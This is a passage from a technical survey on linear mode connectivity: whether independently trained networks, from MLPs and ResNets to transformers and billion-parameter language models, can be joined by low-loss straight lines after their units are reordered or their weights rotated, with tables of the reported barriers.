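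Two networks can have a low barrier between them without sharing their strongest directions. Ito and colleagues also tested a straight-through estimator, which minimises the loss at the midpoint between the networks, using a different algorithm from the one in *Git Re-Basin*. For VGG-11 and ResNet-20, the barriers were about as low as with weight matching, but the networks were no closer together than before, and their strongest directions remained almost unrelated.

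Ito and colleagues aligned networks B and C to A separately, then measured the barrier between B and C, which they had never matched to each other. This barrier was smaller with weight matching than with the straight-through estimator, and the strongest directions of B and C had become partly aligned. Weight matching therefore seems to find an arrangement that several networks can share, whereas directly minimising the loss between two networks can produce one that suits only that pair.

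## Can independently trained networks be connected without reordering?

Researchers have found two ways to connect independently trained networks by a straight line in weight space without reordering their units. The first is to train very wide networks with strong weight decay. Averaging the weights of two such networks gives a network that classifies almost as well as they do, although the ordinary loss still rises along the line. The second is to change the architecture so that the units in a layer are no longer interchangeable, but these networks connect reliably only when the two runs share large fixed weights.

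### Averages of very wide networks

The alignment papers had treated width as something that helps in finding a good reordering. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* tests the effect of width alone. The experiments average pairs of networks trained from different seeds, leaving the units in the order training produced. As the networks got wider, the averaged network's accuracy rose steadily towards that of the two originals. The table gives midpoint barriers for the wide networks, averaged over three pairs. The loss barriers include a correction described below.

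| Network, width and data | Accuracy barrier (points), not reordered | Accuracy barrier (points), weight matching | Corrected loss barrier, not reordered | Corrected loss barrier, weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 16 times, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Fully connected, 16 times, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| VGG-11, 16 times, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
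| ResNet-20, 32 times, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Without reordering, two of the four kinds of network meet Frankle and colleagues' 2-point threshold for being connected, and the other two come close. These networks are very large for their tasks. At sixteen times the standard width, a network that classifies handwritten digits has 8,192 units in each of three hidden layers and about 140 million weights.

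In three of the four cases, weight matching made the average worse. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were only three pairs and their results differed by several points. According to an appendix to the same paper, matching tends to lower the barrier at every width. But the table provides no evidence that these networks need matching.

Strong weight decay is essential. The networks in the table used a coefficient of 0.003, and when the experimenters cut it to 0.0001, large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20. This may explain why Entezari and colleagues, who used no weight decay, saw no benefit from widening deep networks. Strong decay probably also reduces accuracy. With the same optimiser settings, a later study's ResNet-20s at 16 times the standard width reached 91.9% on CIFAR-10, about what Frankle and colleagues got at the standard width.

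For VGG-11 and ResNet-20, the experimenters also recomputed the batch normalisation statistics of each averaged network from training data, which restores the spread of its activations much as *REPAIR* does. *Harmony in Diversity* found that this step matters a great deal for wide, unaligned VGG-11s. The fully connected networks have no normalisation layers, so they are the clearest example of width alone connecting networks.

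### What the temperature correction does

Accuracy approached that of the original networks, but the ordinary test loss did not. The reason lies in the last step of a classifier. The network produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the logit for class i and T is the temperature, normally 1. Lowering T has the same effect as multiplying all the logits by a number greater than 1. It makes the network more confident but never changes which class comes first.

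Suppose there are two classes, and the correct class's logit is 4 higher than the other's. At temperature T = 1, the network gives the correct class a probability of 98%, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.02. If averaging the weights shrinks both logits to an eighth of their size, the difference falls to 0.5, the probability falls to 62%, and the loss rises to 0.47. The network still predicts the correct class, and setting T to ⅛ restores the original loss.

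The experimenters chose T for each averaged network using 20% of the test images and their labels, then measured the loss on the other 80%. T cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the accuracy results do not depend on this step, but the claim about loss depends entirely on it. A barrier remains on the straight line between the networks when measured with the ordinary loss, which is the loss SGD trains on.

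Setting the temperature to T is equivalent to multiplying the final layer's weights and biases by 1/T. The corrected networks are therefore also points in weight space, but they lie on a path that bends away from the straight line. As with rescaled activations, the loss is low along this nearby path, not along the straight line.

### Why the average behaves like an ensemble

The earlier explanation of connectivity by Zhou and colleagues does not apply here. Each layer of the midpoint network computes a quarter of the sum of four terms, and two of these apply one network's weights, W_A or W_B, to the other's activations, h_B or h_A. In aligned networks, these two terms add up to about the same as the other two, W_A h_A and W_B h_B. In wide networks without alignment, they nearly vanish:

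W_A h_B ≈ 0 and W_B h_A ≈ 0.

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* calls it reciprocal orthogonality when each network's weights map the other network's activations to nearly zero. Both computations then run side by side in the averaged network. Each averaged layer computes approximately ¼(W_A h_A + W_B h_B), which is half the average of what the two layers compute separately, so the signal halves again at every layer.

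If the rectified linear function also preserves sums of the two signals, then for every layer ℓ and mixing value a,

f_ℓ(aW₁ + (1 − a)W₂) = a^ℓ f_ℓ(W₁) + (1 − a)^ℓ f_ℓ(W₂),

where f_ℓ gives the activations of layer ℓ. This is layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity. The derivation leaves out biases. For a network with four layers of weights, the midpoint's logits are 1/16 of the sum of the two networks' logits, or ⅛ of their average. They rank the classes exactly as an ensemble would, meaning a classifier that runs both networks and averages their outputs. Away from the midpoint, the ensemble quickly becomes lopsided. At a = 0.6, the first network already has about five times the weight of the second.

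The measurements fit this account. In the widest networks, the midpoint's logits pointed in almost the same direction as the ensemble's. Activations shrank exponentially with depth in the fully connected networks but not in VGG-11 and ResNet-20, presumably because batch normalisation restored them.

The two networks can be combined without interfering with each other because each layer uses only a small part of its capacity. Width and weight decay both leave a layer's weights with few strong directions relative to its size, and two runs are unlikely to learn the same ones. Most units were nearly inactive, and as width grew, the active units of one run overlapped less with those of the other. Where a unit is active in only one network, the rectified linear function does not mix signals from the two.

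Two findings count against the simpler explanation that wide networks lie in flatter regions of the loss landscape. When the experimenters moved a trained wide network in a random direction, by the distance that separates two independent runs, its loss and accuracy hardly changed. But its hidden activations also stayed the same, whereas two independent runs have different activations. Flatness would also have kept the ordinary loss low along the line between the runs, but the loss did not stay low.

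### Reordering units to keep them apart

If interference between the networks causes the barrier, then a reordering that reduces interference should work at smaller widths. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, search for the permutation P of network B's units that minimises

‖W_A P h_B‖² + ‖W_B Pᵀ h_A‖²,

averaged over inputs. Weight matching pairs units that resemble each other, while this objective places B's activations where A's weights have little effect. The search is another quadratic assignment problem, but each layer has its own, because reordering a layer's outputs does not change their length. The method lets P vary continuously between permutations, improves it step by step, and rounds the result to a permutation.

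The table gives test accuracy in per cent, again for three pairs. Fully connected networks have the standard 512 units per layer, and the statistics are recomputed for all networks with batch normalisation.

| Network, width and data | Originals | Average, not reordered | Weight matching | Reduced interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, standard, MNIST | 97.6 | 93.4 | 97.6 | 97.1 |
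| Fully connected, standard, Fashion-MNIST | 87.9 | 72.5 | 82.9 | 85.1 |
| VGG-11, standard, CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-20, 16 times, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| VGG-11, 2 times, CIFAR-100 | 65.6 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 64.6 |
| ResNet-20, 32 times, CIFAR-100 | 74.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 73.2 |

The third column shows how much width the simple average needs. It also shows that the 2025 result is limited, since ResNet-20s lost 13 points on CIFAR-100 even at 32 times the standard width. With the new reordering, VGG-11s at standard width matched the originals on CIFAR-10. Ordinary weight matching beat the method only on MNIST.

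Ito and colleagues also added the two networks' weights instead of averaging them. If the networks do not interfere, addition gives the sum of their logits at full strength. After reordering, the corrected loss stayed low throughout the triangle formed by A, B and A + B. The same theory predicts that the signal does not shrink along the two edges that meet at A + B. A path from A to B that bends once, at A + B, should therefore keep even the ordinary loss fairly low. Such a path would be an explicit version of the one-bend curves that Garipov and colleagues had to find by training.

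### Making units distinguishable

The second approach tests the role of symmetry by removing it from the architecture. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, fix some of the incoming weights of every unit at random constants:

W′ = M ⊙ W + (1 − M) ⊙ F.

Here ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry, M is a mask of ones and zeros, W holds the trainable weights and F holds the fixed ones. Each unit has its fixed weights in different positions, so exchanging the trainable weights of two units no longer swaps the units. For fully connected networks with the fixed weights set to zero, Lim and colleagues prove that no reordering preserves the structure of the network. In practice they make the fixed weights much larger than the trained ones. In one example, the fixed weights have a standard deviation of 1, compared with about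 0.03 for the trained weights.

A second design leaves all the weights trainable and changes the non-linear function. It multiplies each unit's value by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on a fixed random mixture of all the units in the layer, so the units are again not interchangeable.

Both runs in a pair share the mask and the constants but start from different random trainable weights. The table gives the barrier in test loss at the midpoint, averaged over at least five pairs. The last row is for a graph neural network, which classifies the nodes of a graph.

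| Network and data | Standard | Aligned with *Git Re-Basin* | Gated units | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, 8 times width, CIFAR-10 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Graph neural network | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Fixed weights lowered the barrier at least as much as alignment did in every case. They nearly removed it for the wide ResNets, but a substantial barrier remained at standard width. The gated design helped much less, although it also provably has fewer symmetries.

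In one large collection of small ResNets, independently trained networks with fixed weights were farther apart than standard ones, so the connected networks were not unusually close together. They were also harder to train. Standard ResNets needed 11 epochs to reach 70% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the most asymmetric ones needed up to 72. In the same collection, average test accuracy was 64.0% with fixed weights and 73.8% without them.

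Lim and colleagues acknowledge that large constants may affect the loss landscape in ways unrelated to symmetry. The runs are also less independent than two ordinary runs, because they share a set of large weights throughout training.

### What makes a unit identifiable

Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* why formally breaking the symmetry may not be enough. They call units (neurons) identifiable if the same units consistently learn the same features across independent runs. Whether this happens depends on which functions each unit can compute on the inputs it actually receives, and on the smallest norm of trainable weights that produces each function.

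Suppose the inputs to a layer have four entries but depend on only two numbers, s and t:

x = (s, εs, t, εt).

Unit 1 can use only the first and last entries, and unit 2 only the middle two, but each can still compute any combination of s and t. With ε = 0.1, unit 1 obtains s with a weight of 1, while unit 2 needs a weight of 10. The squared norm is 2 if unit 1 computes s and unit 2 computes t, and 200 if they swap roles. Weight decay and SGD's tendency towards small weights should therefore favour the same assignment in every run. With ε = 1, both assignments have the same squared norm, so nothing makes the runs agree, even though the mask still gives the two units different entries.

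Image data are closer to the second case. A unit that lacks one pixel can usually infer it easily from neighbouring pixels. Bürgin and colleagues prove that random masks have little effect on costs when the variation in the inputs is spread over many entries.

Large fixed weights are more effective because they give each unit a different starting function. When they dominate the trainable weights, the cost of swapping units i and j is approximately

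(2/μ)‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²,

where vᵢ is the part of unit i's fixed weights that lies in directions in which the inputs vary, and μ is the share of weights that remain trainable. A swap is cheap if two units have nearly the same v. For m units and inputs with k independent directions, the lower bound on the smallest gap between units scales as

σ√k · m^(−2/k),

where σ is the scale of the fixed weights. With 64 units, this expression equals 0.02σ for k = 2, 1.0σ for k = 8 and 4.4σ for k = 32. In two dimensions, 64 units cannot all be far apart, so some pairs remain almost interchangeable.

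Experiments with 64-unit networks trained on artificial data supported this. Accuracy at the midpoint fell by 46.4 points for k = 2, 15.7 for k = 8 and 6.1 for k = 32, although the architecture was equally asymmetric in all three cases. These figures come from only two pairs of networks per setting.

Experiments on real images compared fixing some weights at zero with fixing them at large values. Both break the exact symmetry, but fully connected networks on MNIST still had a high barrier when the fixed weights were zero, and reordering the units lowered it about as well as in standard networks. With large fixed weights, the barrier disappeared for fully connected networks and shrank for ResNets on CIFAR-10. As the fixed weights grew, the original order of the units also became nearly the best match by activations. Fixing weights at zero did connect networks in an artificial task with two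 independent inputs when each input occupied a single entry, but not when copies of it filled many entries.

Large fixed weights also make a layer more nearly linear in its trainable weights. A rectified linear unit is nonlinear only where its input crosses zero, and if the fixed part dominates that input, the units in both runs switch on for almost the same inputs. Bürgin and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed inputs, the error from averaging the weights of one layer shrinks as β^(3/2), where β is the largest ratio of trainable to fixed weights. The fixed weights then play much the same role as the shared initialisation in the linear argument for copies of one network. They also limit what the layer can learn, which fits the slow training that Lim and colleagues observed.

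This complicates the evidence from symmetry breaking. Increasing the fixed weights makes units identifiable but also makes the layer more linear, and either change could lower the barrier. The best match by activations shows that identifiability did increase, but the experiments do not separate its effect from that of linearity.

### Is the order of the units the source of the barrier?

The networks whose fixed weights are zero are good evidence that differences in unit order can cause a barrier. No reordering preserves their exact structure, yet similar features still ended up in different units in independent runs, and reordering the units to match lowered the barrier. The relevant symmetry is therefore approximate and depends on the data, so we cannot predict whether two runs will connect by counting an architecture's exact symmetries.

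Accuracy hardly falls along the straight line between two very wide, independently trained networks, even though their units are in unrelated orders. So a difference in order is not enough to cause an accuracy barrier. It lowers accuracy when one network's weights act strongly on the other's activations. Matching the units turns this interference into useful signal, and greater width can make the interference negligible.

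Taken literally, Entezari and colleagues' formula means that sufficiently wide networks connect without reordering. The 2025 result suggests that this is close to true for accuracy when weight decay is strong. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* also reports that randomly shuffling the units before averaging does no harm in wide networks, but this adds little evidence, because random initialisation already puts the units in a random order.

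A successful reordering also does not show that two networks learned the same features. Ito and colleagues trained one fully connected network on MNIST and another on Fashion-MNIST, reordered the second to reduce interference, and added the weights. The combined network's logits had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with those of an ensemble of the two. They also combined ResNet-20s trained on separate halves of the CIFAR-10 classes, so that each output stood for one class from each half. The combined network was 83.3% accurate on the pooled test images, compared with 79.5% for the ensemble. Weight matching did worse on these pairs than no reordering. Entezari and colleagues' conjecture could therefore hold for many pairs of networks even if the idea behind it, that independent runs learn the same units in a different order, is wrong for those pairs.

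## Do the results hold for transformers?

The results hold only partly for transformers. Researchers have removed the barrier between small image transformers trained from different initialisations, but they had to do more to the weights than reorder units. Aligning independently trained language models greatly lowers the barrier between them but usually doesn't remove it completely. In several reports of connected transformers, the networks also share most of their weights, so it matters which parts were trained separately.

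### Heads, the residual stream and normalisation

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of text or patches of an image. It represents each token as a list of d numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the lists, computes a change to each list and adds it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

A layer has two blocks. The feed-forward block is a small network with one hidden layer, which treats every token separately. The attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads side by side, each with four weight matrices. If the rows of X are the tokens' lists, a head computes

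softmax(XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ / √d_h) · XW_V W_O,

where d_h is the size of the head. The softmax part sets how much each token takes from every other token, and W_V and W_O determine what it takes. The block adds up the outputs of its heads.

Most current transformers also normalise the stream before passing it to each block. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's d numbers and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm only divides by their root mean square. Both then usually multiply each number by a learned gain.

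### Why reordering units is not enough

Permuting the hidden units of a feed-forward block leaves its output unchanged, as in any fully connected network. The same is true of the heads in an attention block, because the block only adds up their outputs.

Inside a head there is more freedom. In a feed-forward block, the non-linear function lets few changes through other than a reordering. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, point out that no such function stands between W_Q and W_K, or between W_V and W_O. Take any invertible matrix M, and replace W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ. The attention scores depend only on the product

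W_Q M · M⁻¹W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ,

so they stay the same. In the same way, W_V M and M⁻¹W_O give the same output as W_V and W_O. Zhang and colleagues used only the rotations among these matrices, for which the best match between two heads has an exact formula. Either way the possible changes form a continuum, and two training runs have no reason to settle on the same one.

The residual stream can also be rotated or reflected, provided the whole network uses the same transformation G. G does not change the length of a vector, so RMSNorm(xG) = RMSNorm(x)G. If everything that enters the stream is multiplied by G, and every block undoes G when it reads from the stream, the network computes the same function as before. Suppose network A stores a feature along the direction (1, 0), and network B stores it along (0.6, 0.8). A rotation can make the two directions equal, but reordering B's coordinates cannot.

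Rotating the stream mixes coordinates that have different learned gains, so one must first fold the gains into the weights of the next block. For layer normalisation, one must also build the subtraction of the mean into the weights that write to the stream. According to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), without this rewriting the stream allows only reorderings under layer normalisation, and reorderings with sign changes under RMSNorm. Straight lines that depend on a rotation therefore join the rewritten networks, which compute the same functions as the originals but with different weights.

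Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, had tried reordering alone. They took five standard-size BERT models, each with about 110 million weights, that differed in both initialisation and data order. They matched units by the correlation of their activations. For the attention heads, they first found the best order of units within every possible pair of heads, then paired the heads to maximise the total correlation. They used a single order for the residual stream across the entire network.

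Across the ten pairs, the barriers were lower than with plain averaging but did not disappear, both for the pre-trained models and after fine-tuning on language tasks. Verma and Elbayad suggest that using a single order for the residual stream is part of the difficulty, because it leaves the search few choices.

### Small transformers trained from scratch

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, added the rotation, and *BUMP* credits them with the first linear mode connectivity between transformers. They sort the available changes into four classes:

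| Class | What it allows | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reordering | Feed-forward units with a smooth non-linear function |
| Semi-permutation | Reordering, and splitting one unit into weighted copies | Rectified linear units, attention heads |
| Orthogonal | Rotation and reflection | Residual stream with RMSNorm |
| Invertible | Any reversible linear map | Inside a head |

Splitting works because ReLU(x) = ReLU(αx) + ReLU((1 − α)x) for any α between 0 and 1. Splitting is useful only when one network has more units or heads than the other, because the definition allows only ordinary reorderings when the numbers are equal.

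The alignment begins with weight matching, extended to the new classes. An exact formula gives the rotation that brings B's stream weights closest to A's, and heads are paired by comparing their products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O. Theus and colleagues then refine the result with training data:

1. Store the reorderings and the rotation from weight matching as freely adjustable matrices.
2. Replace each of these with the nearest permutation or orthogonal matrix, and apply them to B.
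3. Mix A with the transformed B, at a random mixing value between 0.4 and 0.6, and compute the loss on a batch of training data.
4. Use the gradient to change the adjustable matrices, but not the weights of either network, and return to step 2.

They tested this on vision transformers and two small language models of the GPT-2 type, all with six layers. Their published dimensions imply about 3 million and 45 million weights. All the networks were trained independently from scratch. The table gives the barrier in test loss. "Activation matching" is Verma and Elbayad's method.

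| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows show the effect of the rotation alone. Including it removes the barrier between the vision transformers, which otherwise remains substantial even when the alignment is trained on the loss. These transformers were only modestly wide, whereas the ResNets in *Git Re-Basin* had to be 32 times wider than usual.

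The search is guided by the loss, but it has limited freedom to flatten the line. A rotation in 256 dimensions has only about 33,000 free parameters, roughly 1% of the number of weights, whereas the bend in one of Garipov and colleagues' curves has as many free parameters as the network. The search also depends on a good start. It reached a barrier of zero within one or two epochs when it started from the weight-matching solution, but a barrier remained after 15 epochs when it didn't. The search hardly changed the reorderings, and most of its corrections to the rotation were small. Weight matching had evidently come close, but slight errors in the rotation were enough to leave a barrier.

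It is less clear whether the path is straight in the original weights. Theus and colleagues treat the two products as the representation of each head, and *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, which builds on their procedure, describes that procedure as rewriting the attention weights in this form. If the mixtures average the products, they do not average the four original matrices. An average of two such products can also have twice the rank of either one, which is more than a head of the original size can represent.

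For the language models, the remaining 0.41 is not negligible, because a loss higher by that amount means the model typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability. The comparison also involves only one pair.

Theus and colleagues also aligned vision transformers of different widths, with 256 and 512 numbers per token. A rectangular matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 can embed the smaller stream in the larger one without changing the function, which makes the two sets of weights comparable. On the line between the aligned networks, the loss still rose noticeably near the smaller one. They describe the result as a zero-loss path found by shifting the mixing values towards the larger network, but the loss is low on only part of the line, so the two networks are not linearly connected.

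### AdamW and Muon

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* repeats the language-model experiment more broadly, using GPT-2 models of about 30 and 50 million weights, five random seeds and five collections of text. Each model trained from scratch on about 983 million tokens. The study also compares two optimisers, AdamW and Muon. AdamW is a version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate step. Muon, introduced in 2024, adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that it acts about equally strongly in all directions.

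After alignment by the method of Theus and colleagues, the straight-line barrier was 0.26 to 0.45 for pairs trained with AdamW and 0.18 to 0.43 for pairs trained with Muon. The remaining barrier between small language models is therefore not specific to one pair. Adding a trainable bend in the middle of the path reduced the barrier to between 0.01 and 0.06. The models are thus mode connected, but present methods do not quite make them linearly connected.

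AdamW and Muon produce recognisably different weights. In AdamW's matrices a few singular values stand out, while Muon's are more even. The experimenters measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. On a bent path from an AdamW model to a Muon model, the stable rank rose steadily from 61 to 140, while the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55. Networks partway along such paths had lower loss on unfamiliar text than would be expected from the losses at the two ends. These results are for bent paths, so they do not show whether a straight line could join the two kinds of solution.

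The study's theory also concerns paths of any shape, and it covers only networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. If training with weight decay λ converges, AdamW ends with no weight larger than 1/λ in magnitude, and Muon ends with no weight matrix that stretches an input by more than a factor of 1/λ. For either optimiser, the zero-loss solutions within its limit form one connected set once the network is wide enough. For Muon, a sufficient width is four times the number of patterns in which a unit can be on for some training examples and off for others. That number can grow as n^r for n examples whose data matrix has rank r, so the guarantee would require an impractically wide network for ordinary data. Whether AdamW's set touches Muon's depends on the data and the strength of the weight decay.

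### Networks that share most of their weights

Two other studies cover larger datasets and more architectures, but mostly with networks that differ only in some layers.

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward block with several small networks, called experts, and a gate that scores them for each token. The layer's output is a weighted sum over all the experts or over the few with the highest scores. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* that the gating has only two symmetries, except at exceptional weights or when only one expert is active. The symmetries are reordering the experts together with their scores and adding the same amount to every score. Adding the same amount never affects the barrier, so only the reordering matters for alignment.

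Their method first pairs the experts of the two networks by comparing either the experts' gate weights or a summary of their internal weights that does not depend on the order of the hidden units. It then applies weight matching to the units within each pair. Both stages are linear assignment problems and need no data.

In their experiments, Tran and colleagues started from a pre-trained transformer and replaced the feed-forward block in the first layer, the last layer or every layer with a mixture of experts that had random initial weights. They trained only the new layers, three times with different seeds, so any two networks in a comparison had identical attention weights. The largest network had 12 layers, and each mixture had up to 16 experts.

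The aligned networks were connected in every setting, including vision transformers on ImageNet and GPT-2 on the One Billion Word dataset. On CIFAR-10, with one layer replaced, alignment reduced the barrier to between 4% and 11% of its size under plain averaging. The results depended heavily on the order of the experts. With four experts there are 24 possible orders, and bad ones did little better than no alignment. The order the method chose usually ranked between second and fifth.

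So experts trained from different random weights can be aligned inside a common network, where the frozen layers give both networks the same residual stream coordinates. Transformers trained entirely independently are harder to align because their residual streams may use different coordinates.

The same group turned to attention in 2026. Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so a transformer needs some encoding of their positions. An absolute encoding adds a vector for each position to the input and leaves the symmetries of the heads as they were. A rotary encoding, common in recent language models, instead rotates pairs of coordinates inside each head by an angle that depends on position. The score between tokens at positions m and n becomes

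x_m W_Q R_(m−n) W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ,

where R_(m−n) is a rotation that depends on the distance between them. An invertible matrix M and its inverse now have R_(m−n) between them, and they cancel only if M commutes with every such rotation. This leaves one rotation and one scaling for each pair of coordinates. For a head of size 64, the freedom shrinks from 4,096 numbers to 64. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that for almost all weights no other symmetry between W_Q and W_K survives. The maps between W_V and W_O are unaffected.

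In their experiments on six-layer transformers with only the first attention layer retrained from random weights, pairing the heads left between 62% and 91% of the loss barrier. Rotating within each head reduced this to between 10% and 16%, and the full method left at most about 12%. Even in a single attention layer, reordering alone therefore misses most of the reduction that alignment can achieve.

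Tran and colleagues also reinitialised the whole network, so that the two networks were trained independently throughout. They could then connect the networks only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three large collections of text, the barrier remained for every seed and head order they tried. They suggest that the loss landscape becomes too complex at this scale, but their alignment method may be the cause. It matches heads and feed-forward units by their weights and apparently does not rotate the residual stream, and this rotation made the decisive difference for Theus and colleagues.

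### The largest language models tested so far

The largest language models anyone has reported aligning have about 7 billion weights. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) used pairs of already released models. Their method keeps the reorderings from weight matching and trains the rotation of the residual stream together with the maps inside the attention heads. It also transforms both networks, whereas earlier methods held one fixed.

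Transforming both networks makes the search easier but does not make any new mixtures possible. Applying G_A to the first network and G_B to the second has the same effect on the mixtures as applying G_B G_Aᵀ to the second alone. For a Pythia language model with 1 billion weights, weight matching left a barrier of 4.75, no better than plain averaging. Theus and colleagues' method reduced it to 0.42, and the new method reduced it to 0.23. Removing the maps between W_Q and W_K did not change the barrier for a Pythia model with 160 million weights, as expected if its rotary encoding leaves those maps little freedom.

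The next table gives perplexity along the line between the two models in each of five pairs, measured on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. "Near the ends" means one tenth of the way along the line from either end.

| Pair | Barrier, unaligned | Barrier, aligned | Perplexity at the ends | Near the ends | Highest on the line |
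|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 6.28 | 0.18 | 71.3 and 64.7 | 45.4 and 47.8 | 82.5 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 | 17.7 and 17.6 | 13.0 and 13.1 | 22.3 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2 and 13.0 | 9.7 and 9.8 | 15.7 |
| Hugging Face, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 | 15.7 and 15.0 | 11.7 and 11.9 | 26.7 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8 and 11.6 | 9.8 and 10.1 | 51.8 |

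The small barriers for Pythia make the result look better than it is. From either end of the path, perplexity first drops well below its starting value, then climbs to a peak in the middle. It probably drops because Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText, which adapted the mixtures, but not the original models, to these articles. Measured between the two low points, as in the convexity gap that Juneja and colleagues used for BERT, the hump for the 6.9-billion-parameter model is about 0.48 in loss instead of 0.18.

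Although the line was nearly flat on WikiText, performance on other tasks fell much more. The two original 1-billion-parameter Pythia models scored about 84% on a test of school science questions, and the aligned mixture scored 64%. On a test of physical common sense with two options per question, where guessing would give 50%, accuracy fell from 71% to 56%. Li and Shen think that training the alignment on more text might help.

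Their vision transformers gave similar results on ImageNet. Two large ones had accuracies of 85.8% and 83.0%, and their least accurate mixture after alignment reached 69.4%, compared with 0.1% for plain averaging. That still leaves a barrier of 15 percentage points, while Frankle and colleagues allowed only 2 for networks to count as connected.

The pairs also differ in how independent they are. The two Hugging Face models were trained on different collections of text. In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. Li and Shen do not report whether the two models started from different weights. A shared initialisation could make the models easier to align, but it would not by itself explain the low barriers after alignment, because the barriers before alignment are so high. Pythia and OLMo have different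 barriers at about 7 billion weights, so size alone does not determine the barrier. Li and Shen name training data, initialisation and optimisation as possible causes, but no experiment has yet varied these one at a time in models this large.

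## Is there a single low-loss region once symmetries are removed?

This question is still open. Most successful alignments match two networks at a time, using a reordering of hidden units chosen for that pair. A single region would require each network to have one ordering that works with all the others at once. Evidence that such orderings exist comes mostly from wide networks and is weaker than the evidence for pairs. Theorems about trained networks cover only simple architectures and rely on assumptions that practical networks rarely meet.

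### Weak, simultaneous and strong connectivity

Sharma, Kwok and colleagues separated three claims in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024). P[B] denotes network B with its hidden units reordered by P, and Q denotes the rule that chooses the reordering.

| Claim | What the reordering may depend on | What must be linearly connected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Both networks, A and B | A and Q(A, B)[B] |
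| Simultaneous weak | Both sequences of networks, but not the stage t | Aₜ and Q(A, B)[Bₜ], at every stage t |
| Strong | One network alone | Q(A)[A] and Q(B)[B], for every A and B |

Strong connectivity implies weak connectivity. Applying Q(A)⁻¹ to both Q(A)[A] and Q(B)[B] leaves every loss on the line between them unchanged, so if those two networks are connected, A is connected to B reordered by Q(A)⁻¹Q(B). Like weak connectivity, simultaneous connectivity concerns only two runs, but it requires a single reordering to work at every stage of training or pruning.

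Entezari and colleagues' theorem about networks at random initialisation proves only the weak claim. The difference between the weak and strong claims matters when averaging three or more networks, because each network must then have a single order for its hidden units.

### Why connecting every pair is not enough

Take three networks with two hidden units each, and suppose that the units' incoming weights are vectors of length 1 in a plane, pointing in these directions:

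| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 180° |
| B | 60° | 240° |
| C | 120° | 300° |

Every pair of networks has a matching in which partnered units point 60° apart. A and B match in the order listed, and so do B and C, but matching C with A requires swapping C's units, which pairs 120° with 180° and 300° with 0°. Averaging two vectors of length 1 that are 60° apart gives a vector of length 0.87, while averaging two that are 120° apart gives one of length 0.5. If a network can still do the task with vectors of length 0.87 but not 0.5, every pair can be connected and the weak claim holds.

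The strong claim fails. If A keeps its order, B must keep its order to match A, and C must keep its order to match B, but then the matched units of A and C are 120° apart. If we swap A's units instead, we must also swap B's and C's, so the matched units of A and C are still 120° apart.

The problem is that following the matches from A to B to C and back to A returns A's units in the wrong order. Under strong connectivity this cannot happen, because the matches for the three pairs cancel:

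Q(A)⁻¹Q(B) · Q(B)⁻¹Q(C) · Q(C)⁻¹Q(A) = identity.

An algorithm that aligns each pair separately does nothing to enforce this condition.

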